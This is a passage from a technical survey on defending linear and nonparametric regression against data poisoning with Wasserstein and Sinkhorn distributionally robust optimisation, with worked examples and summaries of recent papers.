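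Its guarantee has no distance term, so it holds wherever the attacker puts the poison. For ordinary least squares with poison making up one sixth of the data, the best solution has a mean squared error at most 1.25 times that of the clean model on some subset containing 80% of the clean records. For a poisoned fraction $\beta$ below one half, the factor is $(1-\beta)/(1-2\beta)$. We can't tell from the bound which clean records it covers, and the solution could fit the rest badly. The bound also applies only to the best possible subset, and the algorithm may stop at a worse one.

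In the experiments, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. The older robust methods did much worse. Huber regression, which uses a linear rather than squared loss for large residuals, had more than three times the error of undefended ridge regression in one case. But TRIM requires the number of poisoned records, which a defender seldom knows.

Later work weakened the case for trimming. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) introduced an attack that needs less knowledge of the target, and reported that a new defence held up on 26 datasets. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker a second aim, to avoid detection. Its attack on ridge regression balances damage against the risk of detection, which is low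 for poison points about one residual standard deviation above or below the clean regression line. These points do not have large residuals, so TRIM keeps them and may remove genuine records instead.

They tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, a method that removes records with unusual gradients, on four datasets including Boston Housing. When the attacker cared mostly about stealth, most defences gave a larger error than no defence. (Stealth has a price for the attacker, since the undefended model suffers less from such poison.)

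A Wasserstein ball can cover stealthy poison with the smallest radius. If 20% of the records have labels displaced by one residual standard deviation $\sigma$, and their features are distributed like the clean ones, the contamination term is at most $0.2\sigma$. An attacker who also picks unusual features to tilt the line adds to the distance. A moderate radius could still cover that attack, but this only guarantees the ceiling on the loss. If the ball allows only labels to move, the fitted line would stay tilted.

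Whether the penalty would help in practice is unknown. Neither Jagielski and colleagues nor the 2026 study of stealthy attacks includes Wasserstein DRO in its comparison of existing defences, and there appears to be no published test of Farokhi's method against poison optimised for regression. The ridge and lasso results are the nearest evidence. A fair test would let the attacker know the penalty and fix the rule for choosing the radius before anyone sees the clean test error.

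## When Wasserstein DRO gives good linear regressions under small adversarial changes

If the clean data are noisy, an upper bound on the clean loss is a poor guide to the quality of the fit. Suppose the best possible model has a loss of 100, and DRO guarantees a loss of at most 110. The fitted coefficients may be perfect, or they may add as much as 10 units of avoidable loss. Regret measures only the avoidable part, which is the model's loss minus the smallest loss that any model in the class could have on the same distribution. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study how small the regret can be when an attacker may change every record slightly. They find that DRO's regret is about as small as any method's when each record has one label, but can be much larger than that of the best methods when each record has many labels.

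### Regret and four ways to fit the model

Each record now has $p$ features $X$ and $m$ labels $Y$, and the model predicts $AX$, where $A$ is an $m\times p$ matrix of coefficients. The loss is $L(A,P)=\mathbb E_P\|AX-Y\|^2$, and the regret is

$$R(A,P)=L(A,P)-\min_{A'}L(A',P).$$

The learner sees a corrupted distribution $\tilde P$ and knows a radius $\rho$ such that $W_2(\tilde P,P)\le\rho$. What counts is the regret on the clean distribution $P$. (The bounds also cover the reverse case, in which the training data are clean and the data shift afterwards.) Nietert and Kuhn compare four methods:

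$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary least squares:}\quad &\min_A\ L(A,\tilde P)\\
\text{DRO:}\quad &\min_A\ \sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\tilde P)\le\rho} L(A,Q)\\
\text{minimax regret optimisation:}\quad &\min_A\ \sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\tilde P)\le\rho} R(A,Q)\\
\text{spectral-norm regularisation:}\quad &\min_A\ L(A,\tilde P)+\rho^2\|A\|_{\rm op}^2
\end{aligned}$$

The operator norm $\|A\|_{\rm op}$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. With a single label, this norm is the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector, so spectral-norm regularisation becomes ridge regression with penalty weight $\rho^2$.

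DRO and minimax regret optimisation differ only in what the imagined opponent tries to increase, which is the loss in DRO and the regret in minimax regret optimisation. The loss on any distribution $Q$ is the regret plus the noise in $Q$ that no linear model can remove. DRO's opponent can raise the loss by increasing either part, and may use its whole budget to add noise. If it does, DRO picks the coefficients $A$ that do best against the added noise, whether or not they are close to the right ones. Under minimax regret, adding unavoidable noise doesn't help the opponent, so it has to look for distributions on which a different $A$ would have done better.

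### The condition number

For a small radius, the difficulty of a problem depends on one number. If the clean features vary in every direction, the best achievable worst-case regret is $\kappa\rho^2$ plus terms that vanish faster than $\rho^2$, where

$$\kappa=1+\lambda_{\max}\Big(AA^\top+\frac{\Sigma_E}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_X)}\Big).$$

Here $A$ contains the best coefficients on the clean data, and $\Sigma_E$ is the matrix of second moments (average squares and products) of the residuals. $\Sigma_X$ is the same matrix for the features, and its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_X)$, is the smallest average squared size of the features along any direction. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, corresponds to the combination of labels that is easiest to attack. Nietert and Kuhn call $\kappa$ the condition number. The 1 comes from changes to the labels, and the eigenvalue term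 comes from changes to the features.

The formula is easy to derive for one feature and one label. Let $y=\theta x+e$, where $x$ has mean zero and variance $v$, and $e$ is noise of variance $\sigma^2$ unrelated to $x$. An attacker moves each feature by $w$ and each label by $u$, with $\mathbb E[w^2+u^2]\le\rho^2$. To first order, the least-squares slope changes by

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\,u\,x+w\,(e-\theta x)\,]}{v}.$$

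The attacker does most damage by making $u$ proportional to $x$ and $w$ proportional to $e-\theta x$. This changes the slope by $\rho\sqrt{v+\theta^2v+\sigma^2}/v$. An error of $\Delta$ in the slope costs a regret of $v\Delta^2$, so the regret is

$$\rho^2\Big(1+\theta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{v}\Big)=\kappa\rho^2 .$$

With a slope of 2, a residual variance of 1 and a feature variance of 0.25, $\kappa=1+4+4=9$. At $\rho=0.1$, the best achievable regret is then about 0.09, which corresponds to a slope error of 0.6. An attacker who can change only the labels can cause a slope error of at most 0.2 and a regret of at most 0.01, so the features are much more vulnerable than the labels here. A steep slope makes the features vulnerable because any error in $x$ is multiplied by $\theta$. Low feature variance relative to the noise also makes them vulnerable, because a small change in the feature can then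 create a false correlation with the residuals.

The derivation used ordinary least squares, which therefore has the best regret to leading order in this example. DRO does somewhat worse because it adds a penalty of $\rho\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$ to the root-mean-square error, which pulls the slope towards zero by about $\rho\sigma\theta/(v\sqrt{1+\theta^2})$, or 0.36 here. An attacker who also lowers the slope adds 0.6 to this shift, and the regret rises to about 0.23. The same calculation shows that, with one feature, one label and a small radius, DRO's worst-case regret is at most four times the best achievable.

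Nietert and Kuhn prove that, for any number of features and labels, all four methods are within a constant factor of the best regret as $\rho$ shrinks. The constants in the bounds are too large to give useful numerical guarantees. In the example with $\rho=0.1$, the proven bound is $76\kappa\rho^2$, or about 7, for least squares and $304\kappa\rho^2$, or about 27, for DRO, while a model that always predicts zero has a regret of 1. The theorems show how regret grows with $\rho$ and $\kappa$, but a modeller would need simulations to learn its actual size.

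### When the changes are not small

Least squares loses its protection once $\rho$ is comparable to the spread of the weakest feature. Suppose every clean label is zero and the only feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that $\kappa=1$. With $\rho=1$, an attacker can divide the feature by 100 and set each label to the feature's original value. The corrupted data then lie exactly on a line of slope 100. Least squares fits that line, and its regret on clean data is $0.25\times100^2=2500$. The attacker can make the regret arbitrarily large by shrinking the feature further. On the same data, ridge regression with weight $\rho^2=1$ gives a slope of 0.0025, and DRO gives about 0.005.

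The main theorem compares the methods at any fixed radius, over all clean distributions with condition number at most $\kappa$. The table gives the theorem's rates for $\kappa\ge2$, up to constant factors.

| Method | Worst-case regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | unbounded | closed formula |
| DRO | $\big(\sqrt{\min(p,m)}\,\kappa+\sqrt{m\kappa}\big)\rho^2$ | convex problem |
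| Minimax regret optimisation | $\kappa\rho^2$ | convex problem |
| Spectral-norm regularisation | $\kappa\rho^2$ | fast gradient method |

No method can improve on $\kappa\rho^2$ by more than a constant factor. DRO's rate is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{\min(p,m)}+\sqrt{m/\kappa}$. With a single label, as in all the regressions in the previous section, DRO is still optimal up to a constant factor, however many features there are. More generally, DRO reaches the best rate whenever a few combinations of labels account for most of the residual noise.

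The proof for minimax regret optimisation uses a lemma that the best clean model has a regret of at most $4\kappa W_2(P,Q)^2$ on any other distribution $Q$. The clean distribution $P$ is in the ball around $\tilde P$, so every distribution in the ball is within $2\rho$ of $P$, and the best clean model has a regret of at most $16\kappa\rho^2$ throughout the ball. Minimax regret optimisation chooses the model with the smallest worst-case regret over the ball, so the regret of that model is also at most $16\kappa\rho^2$ throughout the ball, including on $P$.

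The same comparison for DRO has to use the loss instead of the regret. This comparison leaves a term proportional to $\rho$ times the square root of the total residual noise across all labels, weighted by the coefficients. That total can grow with the number of labels while $\kappa$, which depends only on the worst combination, stays the same.

For a single label, ridge regression achieves the best rate, even though it did badly under the attack of Jagielski and colleagues. These results are compatible because a few distant outliers cause a large change in $W_2$. If 4% of the house records move the greatest possible distance, then $\rho=\sqrt{0.04}\times16.6$, or about 3.3. The best rate is then at least $\rho^2\approx11$, which is useless for labels between 0 and 1.

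### How noise in other labels misleads DRO

Nietert and Kuhn prove DRO's lower bound with two constructions in which the attacker shrinks one feature and leaves the labels unchanged. In a version of the simpler one, the feature $x$ is standard normal, the first label is $0.5x$ with no noise, and the other 256 labels are independent standard normal noise. The condition number is 2. With $\rho=1$, suppose the attacker divides the feature by 8, so that the first label is exactly 4 times the corrupted feature.

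A slope of 4 for the first label is wrong by 3.5 and has a regret of $3.5^2=12.25$ on clean data, but DRO still selects it because of how the opponent attacks. The noisy labels contribute 256 to the loss, which is a total root-mean-square residual of 16. If the opponent spends the budget of 1 on enlarging these residuals, the loss becomes $(16+1)^2=289$. If the opponent instead attacks the first label by moving the feature, which the slope of 4 makes especially damaging, the loss rises only to $256+17=273$, because that label's residual starts at zero. The opponent therefore prefers to attack the noisy labels, so the steep slope does not increase DRO's worst-case loss.

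With the true slope of 0.5, the first label has a residual on the corrupted data, and the worst-case loss is about 289.2. DRO therefore selects a solution with a regret of 12.25 over one with zero regret, to reduce the worst-case loss by less than 0.1%. A small worst-case loss can thus accompany a large regret. The noise is unrelated to the first label, and running DRO on that label alone would give a slope of about 0.13 and a regret of 0.14.

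Spectral-norm regularisation penalises the steep slope directly, however noisy the other labels are. It gives a slope of 0.06 and a regret of 0.19, which is much better than DRO but only slightly better than the 0.25 from ignoring the feature altogether. When the permitted movement is as large as the feature's standard deviation, the corrupted data may contain little usable information about the slope.

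The second construction gives DRO the factor $\sqrt{\min(p,m)}$. It has many features, each predicting its own label, and all but one of the labels are noisy. The attacker again shrinks the feature whose label has no noise.

### Corrupted samples and the experiments

So far the learner has known the whole corrupted distribution. In the finite-sample version, an attacker sees $n$ independent clean records $Z_i$ and replaces them by $\tilde Z_i$, subject to

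$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\tilde Z_i-Z_i\|^2\le\rho^2 .$$

Nietert and Kuhn show that minimax regret optimisation and spectral-norm regularisation still have a regret of order $\kappa\rho^2$ on the clean population, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For data with light tails, the required number of records is of order

$$\Big(p+m+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_E}{\rho^2}\Big),$$

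where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_E$ is the total residual noise and the constant depends on how light the tails are. A separate result requires only finite fourth moments, and it gives an explicit sample size but also a larger radius. For the example with $\kappa=9$, if the data are Gaussian, $\rho=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it asks for 13,500 records and a radius of 0.2 at that sample size.

These requirements are mild compared with those of Farokhi's lemma, because the squared loss of a linear model depends only on second moments, which are much easier to estimate than a whole distribution. But the sample size still has to grow as $1/\rho^2$, or sampling error will be larger than the corruption.

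The simulations use a problem built to make DRO fail. There are as many features as labels, and each label equals its own feature, plus noise of variance 1 for every label except the first, so $\kappa=3$. The attacker multiplies the first feature by $m^{-1/4}$, within a budget of $\rho=1$. Nietert and Kuhn vary $p+m$ from 20 to 400, use $10m^2$ records and average over 10 trials. DRO's regret grows roughly as the square root of the dimension, while the regret of the two alternatives does not.

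At the largest size, 200 features and 200 labels, the regret calculated from the settings for an unlimited sample is about 7.6 for least squares and 8.1 for DRO, because both give the shrunken feature a coefficient of 3.76 instead of 1. Spectral-norm regularisation has a regret of about 0.003. This problem suits it unusually well because all the true coefficients equal 1, and a penalty on the largest stretch pushes the one inflated coefficient back to the level of the others. DRO's regret is also small compared with the 200 of a model that always predicts zero.

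A second simulation fixes the size at 400 and runs the methods with wrong radii, from 0.1 to 20 times the true budget. With a very small radius, all three robust methods behave like least squares. Spectral-norm regularisation is best when the radius is below the true budget, and minimax regret optimisation is best for most larger values. At very large radii, least squares outperforms all three. The theory does not explain this ranking, and Nietert and Kuhn warn that the gaps between methods may not appear on other problems.

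### Label changes that follow the features

The hardest label corruption to undo is a smooth function of the features. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic example. The clean labels are $Y=f_0(X)+e$, where $f_0$ may be any smooth curve, and the learner observes $\tilde Y=Y+g(X)$ with $\mathbb E|g(X)|\le\rho$. Least squares returns $f_0+g$ however large the sample is.

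In the linear example with slope 2 and feature variance 0.25, let $g(x)=x$, so that the attacker adds $x$ to every label. The fitted slope is 3, the attack has size $\rho=0.5$ in $W_2$, and the regret is 0.25, which is exactly $\rho^2$. No method could guarantee a smaller regret, because the learner would see the same data if the true slope were 4 and the attacker had subtracted $x$ from every label, and any estimate of the slope is wrong by at least 1 in one of the two cases. The previous section showed that DRO over a ball in which only labels move leaves the fit unchanged, so here it would keep the slope at 3, which is the best compromise between 2 and 4.

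Liu and colleagues bound only the average size of $g$, as $W_1$ does, so $g$ can be very large on a few records. The squared loss can then be much worse.

Their proposed remedy is DRO over neural networks whose slope cannot exceed a limit $K$. If the loss has bounded slope, as the absolute loss does, they prove that a model with a small excess worst-case loss also has a small excess loss on every distribution in the ball. The excess worst-case loss is at most of the order of

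$$\text{sampling error}+K^{-\alpha/(d+1)}+\rho K ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the true curve. A larger $K$ lets the network follow the curve more closely but also makes it more sensitive to moved data. Liu and colleagues let $K$ grow with the sample, which multiplies $\rho$ by a growing factor. Their final bound therefore tends to zero only if the corruption shrinks fast enough as more data arrive. The same condition applies to their result on classification with wrongly recorded labels. With one feature and $\alpha=1$, the share of wrong labels has to fall faster than $n^{-2/5}$, whereas a poisoned source would usually keep supplying about the same share.

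For a fixed amount of corruption, one can choose a fixed $K$ that balances the last two terms, which gives a bound of order $\rho^{\alpha/(\alpha+d+1)}$, or $\rho^{1/3}$ for one feature and $\alpha=1$. If the attacker changes only labels, ordinary absolute-loss regression has a stronger guarantee. Changing the labels by $\rho$ on average changes any model's loss by at most $\rho$, so the model with the lowest loss on the corrupted data has a loss on the clean data within $2\rho$ of the lowest possible. The theorem is therefore more useful when the attacker can also change the features.

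### A radius that does not depend on the noise level

Theory for clean data offers a convenient rule for choosing the radius. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study squared-loss DRO for every Wasserstein distance $W_k$ with $k$ between 2 and infinity, when only features can move. They show that the worst-case loss equals

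$$\sup_{t_i\ge0,\ \frac1n\sum t_i^k\le\rho^k}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-\theta^\top x_i|+t_i\|\theta\|_*\big)^2 .$$

The opponent can move each record by a different amount $t_i$. At $k=2$ it can concentrate the movement on the records with the largest residuals. As $k$ grows the amounts become more equal, and at $k=\infty$ every record moves by $\rho$.

In this theory, the training labels are $y_i=\theta^{*\top}x_i+e_i$ with ordinary noise, and the error is the average squared difference between fitted and true predictions on the training features. For bounded features and Gaussian noise, the error falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. It falls as $1/n$ if movement is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, few true coefficients are nonzero, and the features are not too strongly correlated. In simulations with ten features, five of them relevant, the error followed the $1/n$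 rate for $k=2$, 3, 6 and $\infty$.

To obtain these rates the radius has to exceed

$$\frac{2\,\|X^\top e\|}{n^{1/k}\,\|e\|_q},\qquad \frac1k+\frac1q=1,$$

where $X$ is the table of features and $e$ the vector of noise terms. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the modeller can set the radius without knowing the noise level. The ordinary lasso has no such property, because its penalty has to be matched to the noise. With ten features between −1 and 1, a radius that satisfies the condition with high probability is about 0.3 for 1,000 records and 0.03 for 100,000.

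This rule is for sampling noise and does not carry over to poisoned labels. The bound with the threshold above holds for any $e$, so $e$ can include the poison. In the example where the attacker adds $x$ to every label, the threshold for $k=2$ is 0.45 for a very large sample and does not shrink with more data. But Stefansson and colleagues also prove that the fitted coefficients are all zero once the radius reaches $\|X^\top y\|/(n^{1/k}\|y\|_q)$, which is 0.42 here. A radius large enough for the error bound therefore makes the model ignore the feature, which gives a squared error of 1, compared with 0.25 for least squares on the same poisoned data.

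When there are more features than records, and no record's features are a linear combination of the others', a radius that is too small instead makes DRO fit every training label exactly, including the poisoned ones. This happens at any radius below some positive threshold, and DRO chooses the smallest coefficients that give the exact fit.

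## Entropic ambiguity sets and the shape of the worst case

The formulas in the previous sections depend on linear models and convenient losses. For most other losses, the maximisation for each training point in the Wasserstein dual may have many local peaks. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021; since published in *Operations Research*) adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which replaces each maximum with a smooth average.

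Wang and colleagues' second reason for the change is the form of the worst case. For $n$ training points, the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball can be concentrated on at most $n+1$ points, even when the real data are continuous. They suspect that such a ball guards against the wrong distributions. The entropy term gives the worst case a smooth density. Neither change was designed for poisoned data, so we have to work out what they imply for it.

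### The Sinkhorn distance

The Sinkhorn distance between the training data $\hat P_n$ and a distribution $Q$ is

$$W_\varepsilon(\hat P_n,Q)=\inf_\pi\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[c(\xi,\hat\xi)]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\log\frac{d\pi(\hat\xi,\xi)}{d\hat P_n(\hat\xi)\,d\nu(\xi)}\Big]\Big\},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over transport plans from $\hat P_n$ to $Q$. The second term is small when the plan spreads each training point's probability widely and large when it concentrates it. The strength $\varepsilon$ sets how much this counts.

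The entropy term measures spread relative to the reference measure $\nu$. The choice of $\nu$ also determines which distributions the ball can contain, because the entropy term is defined only if $Q$ has a density with respect to $\nu$. Wang and colleagues use Lebesgue measure (ordinary length or volume) in all their experiments, so the ball contains only continuous distributions and excludes every finite dataset, including the training data at its centre. A modeller who believes the data are discrete would choose a counting measure instead.

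From here on, let the cost be half the squared distance, $c=\tfrac12\|\xi-\hat\xi\|^2$, and let $\nu$ be Lebesgue measure. The ball then has a simple description. Write $N_i$ for the Gaussian distribution with mean $\hat\xi_i$ and variance $\varepsilon$ in every direction. A distribution $Q$ lies in the ball if we can write it as an equal mixture of $n$ distributions $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n$, one for each training point, with

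$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{KL}(\gamma_i\,\|\,N_i)\le\bar\rho,\qquad \bar\rho=\rho+\frac{\varepsilon d}{2}\log(2\pi\varepsilon).$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $d$ is the number of coordinates. The true centre of the ball is thus the training data blurred by Gaussian noise, which is the only member when $\bar\rho=0$. If $\bar\rho$ is negative, the ball is empty. (The Sinkhorn distance can itself be negative. In one dimension with $\varepsilon=1$, the blurred data are at a distance of about $-0.92$ from the training data. It is easier to think in terms of the effective radius $\bar\rho$.)

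In a Sinkhorn ball, every training point, poisoned or not, keeps a weight of exactly $1/n$, so the opponent can move a bad record's probability elsewhere but cannot remove the record. Shifting a Gaussian by $\Delta$ incurs a penalty of $\varepsilon\times\Delta^2/(2\varepsilon)=\Delta^2/2$, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. For the 100 labels in the first section, a ball that contains the blurred clean labels needs an effective radius of about 12.5 against the attack on one label and 0.125 against the attack that moves every label by 0.5. These radii are half the squared $W_2$ distances, so the entropy term does not make distant outliers any easier to cover.

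### The dual and the worst-case density

As in the Wasserstein case, a price $\lambda$ on the budget separates the problem into one for each training point. Point $i$ chooses $\gamma$ to maximise $\mathbb E_\gamma[\ell]-\lambda\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\|N_i)$. Define the density

$$u_i(\xi)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta,\xi)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\xi-\hat\xi_i\|^2}{\lambda\varepsilon}\Big).$$

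Expanding the logarithms gives the identity

$$\mathbb E_\gamma[\ell]-\lambda\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\|N_i)=\lambda\varepsilon\log\mathbb E_{N_i}\big[e^{\ell(\theta,\xi)/(\lambda\varepsilon)}\big]-\lambda\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\|u_i).$$

The last term is never positive and vanishes when $\gamma=u_i$, so $u_i$ is the best choice and the first term on the right is its value. Adding the budget gives the dual:

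$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\varepsilon(\hat P_n,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\bar\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda\varepsilon\log\mathbb E_{\xi\sim N_i}\big[e^{\ell(\theta,\xi)/(\lambda\varepsilon)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The argument shows only that the left side is at most the right. Wang and colleagues prove equality for any measurable loss, provided the ball is not empty. When the optimal Lagrange multiplier is positive, the worst-case distribution is the average of the densities $u_i$.

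The log-average-exponential replaces the maximum in the Wasserstein dual. If the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, this term equals about 0.51 when $\lambda\varepsilon=10$, 0.62 when $\lambda\varepsilon=1$ and 0.93 when $\lambda\varepsilon=0.1$. It moves from the average of 0.5 towards the maximum of 1 as $\lambda\varepsilon$ decreases, and the whole dual becomes the Wasserstein dual as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero.

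A one-dimensional example makes the difference visible. Let each data point be a number $z$, with loss $az$, and consider a training point at $x$. The Wasserstein opponent maximises $az-\tfrac\lambda2(z-x)^2$ and puts all of the point's probability at $z=x+a/\lambda$. For the Sinkhorn opponent, the exponent of the worst-case density is

$$\frac{az-\tfrac\lambda2(z-x)^2}{\lambda\varepsilon}=-\frac{(z-x-a/\lambda)^2}{2\varepsilon}+\text{constant},$$

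which is a Gaussian with the same mean, $x+a/\lambda$, and variance $\varepsilon$. With $a=2$, $\lambda=4$, $x=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.09$, the Wasserstein opponent moves the point to 1.5, and the Sinkhorn opponent spreads it around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

The average of a linear loss depends only on the mean, not the spread. Minimising over $\lambda$ gives a worst case of $a\bar x+|a|\sqrt{2\bar\rho}$, where $\bar x$ is the average of the training points. The Wasserstein formula is the same, with its own budget in place of $\bar\rho$. If one of the training points is a distant outlier, the worst-case density has a small bump near it, with the same weight as every other bump.

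### What the blur does to a regression

For squared-loss regression in which only the features can move, Wang and colleagues work out the dual explicitly. With $M$ for the average squared residual, the worst case at price $\lambda>2\|\theta\|^2$ is

$$\lambda\bar\rho+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-2\|\theta\|^2}\,M-\frac{\lambda\varepsilon}{2}\log\Big(1-\frac{2\|\theta\|^2}{\lambda}\Big).$$

The first two terms are those of Wasserstein DRO. The third is new, and for large $\lambda$ it is close to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|^2$, the ridge regression penalty. It arises because adding noise of variance $\varepsilon$ to the features raises the average squared error by exactly $\varepsilon\|\theta\|^2$.

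This extra shrinkage helps against some attacks and hurts against others. The previous section's attack adds $x$ to every label and raises the least-squares slope from 2 to 3. With a feature variance of 0.25, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\bar\rho=0$, the blur reduces the slope to $3\times0.25/0.30=2.5$, which halves the error. If the attacker had subtracted $x$ instead, least squares would give a slope of 1, and the blur would reduce it to 0.83, further from the true slope of 2.

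When only labels can move, the same calculation applies with $\|\theta\|^2$ replaced by 1. The coefficients then enter only through $M$, multiplied by a positive number, so the label-only ball still has no effect on the fit, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

### Biased gradients and sampled worst cases

For losses without a closed formula, the natural method is stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a training point, draws some points from the Gaussian around it, and takes a step using the gradient estimated from those draws. Wang and colleagues use a generalisation, stochastic mirror descent. Because the logarithm is taken after averaging, estimates from small samples are too low on average. Suppose $e^{\ell/(\lambda\varepsilon)}$ is 1 or 9 with equal probability. The log of its average is $\log5\approx1.61$, but an estimate from one draw averages 1.10 and an estimate from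 two draws averages 1.35.

The gradient estimate has a related bias. The correct gradient is a weighted average of the gradients at the drawn points, with weights proportional to $e^{\ell/(\lambda\varepsilon)}$, so points with higher loss count for more. With a single draw, that point gets all the weight whatever its loss, and the algorithm trains on noisy copies of the data. The emphasis on high-loss points appears only as the number of draws grows.

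The bias shrinks in proportion to the number of draws, but drawing many points at every step takes a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues use a multilevel estimator. At each step it picks a random level $k$, with probability roughly halving from one level to the next, and draws $2^k$ points. It computes the estimate from all the draws, subtracts the average of the estimates from the two halves of the sample, and divides by the probability of having picked that level. On average, these corrections add up to the estimate from the largest allowed sample, although most steps use only a few draws. A cap on the level leaves a small bias. Without the cap the estimator would be unbiased, but its variance could be infinite, and uncapped versions oscillated in their tests.

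For a fixed $\lambda$, the simple estimator needs on the order of $\eta^{-3}$ draws to come within $\eta$ of the lowest objective value, and the multilevel estimator needs about $\eta^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary training also needs $\eta^{-2}$. An outer search can find the best $\lambda$, or the modeller can tune it directly. The proofs assume that the loss is convex in the parameters, changes at a bounded rate with them, and is bounded. The squared loss on unbounded data fails the last condition.

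Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoids the bounded-loss assumption by sampling from the densities $u_i$ directly. The method uses Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with added noise. Starting near training point $\hat\xi_i$, with step size $s$ and fresh standard Gaussian noise $g$, it repeats

$$\xi\ \leftarrow\ \xi+s\Big(\frac{\nabla_\xi\ell(\theta,\xi)}{\lambda}-(\xi-\hat\xi_i)\Big)+\sqrt{2s\varepsilon}\,g .$$

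Without the noise, this procedure would search for the Wasserstein opponent's move and could get stuck on a local peak. The noise lets the point escape the peak, and after enough steps the point's distribution is close to $u_i$. A gradient step on the sampled point then updates the model. Along with the fitted model, the modeller obtains a sample from the worst case, which is useful for stress tests.

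One version runs a long chain for every model update and needs on the order of $\eta^{-6}$ gradient evaluations to reach a point where the gradient is about $\eta$. The other updates the chains and the model together and needs on the order of $\eta^{-4}$ iterations, under the idealised assumption of infinitely many sampled points. Both guarantees are only for reaching stationary points, which may not be the best solutions.

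Wang also describes the method as minimising the expected loss under the worst-case distribution, but this description leaves out the penalty in the algorithm's objective. In the one-dimensional example with loss $\theta z$, that expected loss is $\theta x+\theta^2/\lambda$, whose derivative is $x+2\theta/\lambda$. The algorithm uses $x+\theta/\lambda$, which is the derivative of the penalised Sinkhorn DRO objective, $\theta x+\theta^2/(2\lambda)$, so it is right for the problem it was meant to solve.

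### Experiments with clean training data

Wang and colleagues compare Sinkhorn DRO with ordinary training (minimising the average loss), Wasserstein DRO and Kullback–Leibler DRO. They do not corrupt the training data in any of their experiments.

| Task | Training data | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing how much stock to order | 10, 30 or 100 clean draws of demand | nothing |
| Choosing a portfolio | 30 to 400 clean draws of returns on 5 to 100 assets | nothing |
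| Classifying images from four datasets | 5,000 to 90,000 clean images | attacks or noise on the features |
| Linear regression on three public datasets | original records | no separate test |

In the stock problem, each unit ordered costs 5 and each unit sold earns 7. Demand follows an exponential distribution, a gamma distribution or a mixture of two truncated normals. Wang and colleagues repeated each setting 200 times and measured what share of the ordinary method's regret each alternative removed. Sinkhorn DRO, with either the distance or half its square as the transport cost, removed the largest share for every sample size and distribution. Kullback–Leibler DRO sometimes did worse than the ordinary method. $W_1$ DRO gives exactly the ordinary solution here, for the same reason as the label-only ball does.

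The portfolio problem gave a similar ranking. Both Wasserstein versions beat ordinary training, and the Sinkhorn versions beat both Wasserstein versions, while the Kullback–Leibler method fell behind as the number of assets grew. These two experiments test protection against small samples. The blur plausibly helps because the true distributions are continuous and a few draws represent them badly.

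Sinkhorn DRO is faster than $W_2$ DRO on some problems and slower on others. With 100 draws of exponential demand, Sinkhorn DRO with the squared cost took 0.11 seconds, while $W_2$ DRO solved on a grid of 200 points took 1.31 seconds. With 100 assets, where the $W_2$ problem has an exact convex form, Sinkhorn DRO took 0.48 seconds and $W_2$ DRO took 0.06 seconds.

For the image data, Wang and colleagues used a pretrained network to convert each image into 512 features, then trained a linear classifier on these with each method. They perturbed the test features with optimised attacks or random noise. The error of the Sinkhorn classifiers rose more slowly than that of the others on all four datasets. The comparison with Wasserstein DRO is weak, however, because that problem is intractable here and they had to use a heuristic that gave poor classifiers.

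The regression experiment uses housing data, car fuel consumption data and a simulated time series. It compares gradient estimators by the objective value they reach and their error on the training data, so it gives no evidence on robustness.

Wang and colleagues' method for choosing $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ in the first two experiments would also need to change for poisoned data. They use five-fold cross-validation, which fits the model on four fifths of the records and scores it on the rest. If a fifth of the records are poisoned at random, about a fifth of each scoring set is poisoned too, so settings score better when their models predict the poisoned records well. Wang and colleagues leave statistical guarantees for suitable settings to future work. The Sinkhorn method of moments, a later proposal, applies the same kind of entropy term to moment conditions.

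### Worst-case moves that do not cross

Entropy is one response to the difficult maximisation in Wasserstein DRO. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, keep the Wasserstein penalty and look for better solutions. Their opponent sends each training point $\hat\xi_i$ to a new position $T(\hat\xi_i)$ so as to maximise the average of

$$\ell(\theta,T(\hat\xi_i))-\lambda\|T(\hat\xi_i)-\hat\xi_i\|^2 .$$

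The best map $T$ is provably cyclically monotone, meaning that no exchange of destinations among the points would reduce the total squared distance travelled. An exchange leaves the collection of destinations unchanged, so the average loss stays the same. If it also reduced the total squared distance, the opponent would do better, and the original map would not be optimal.

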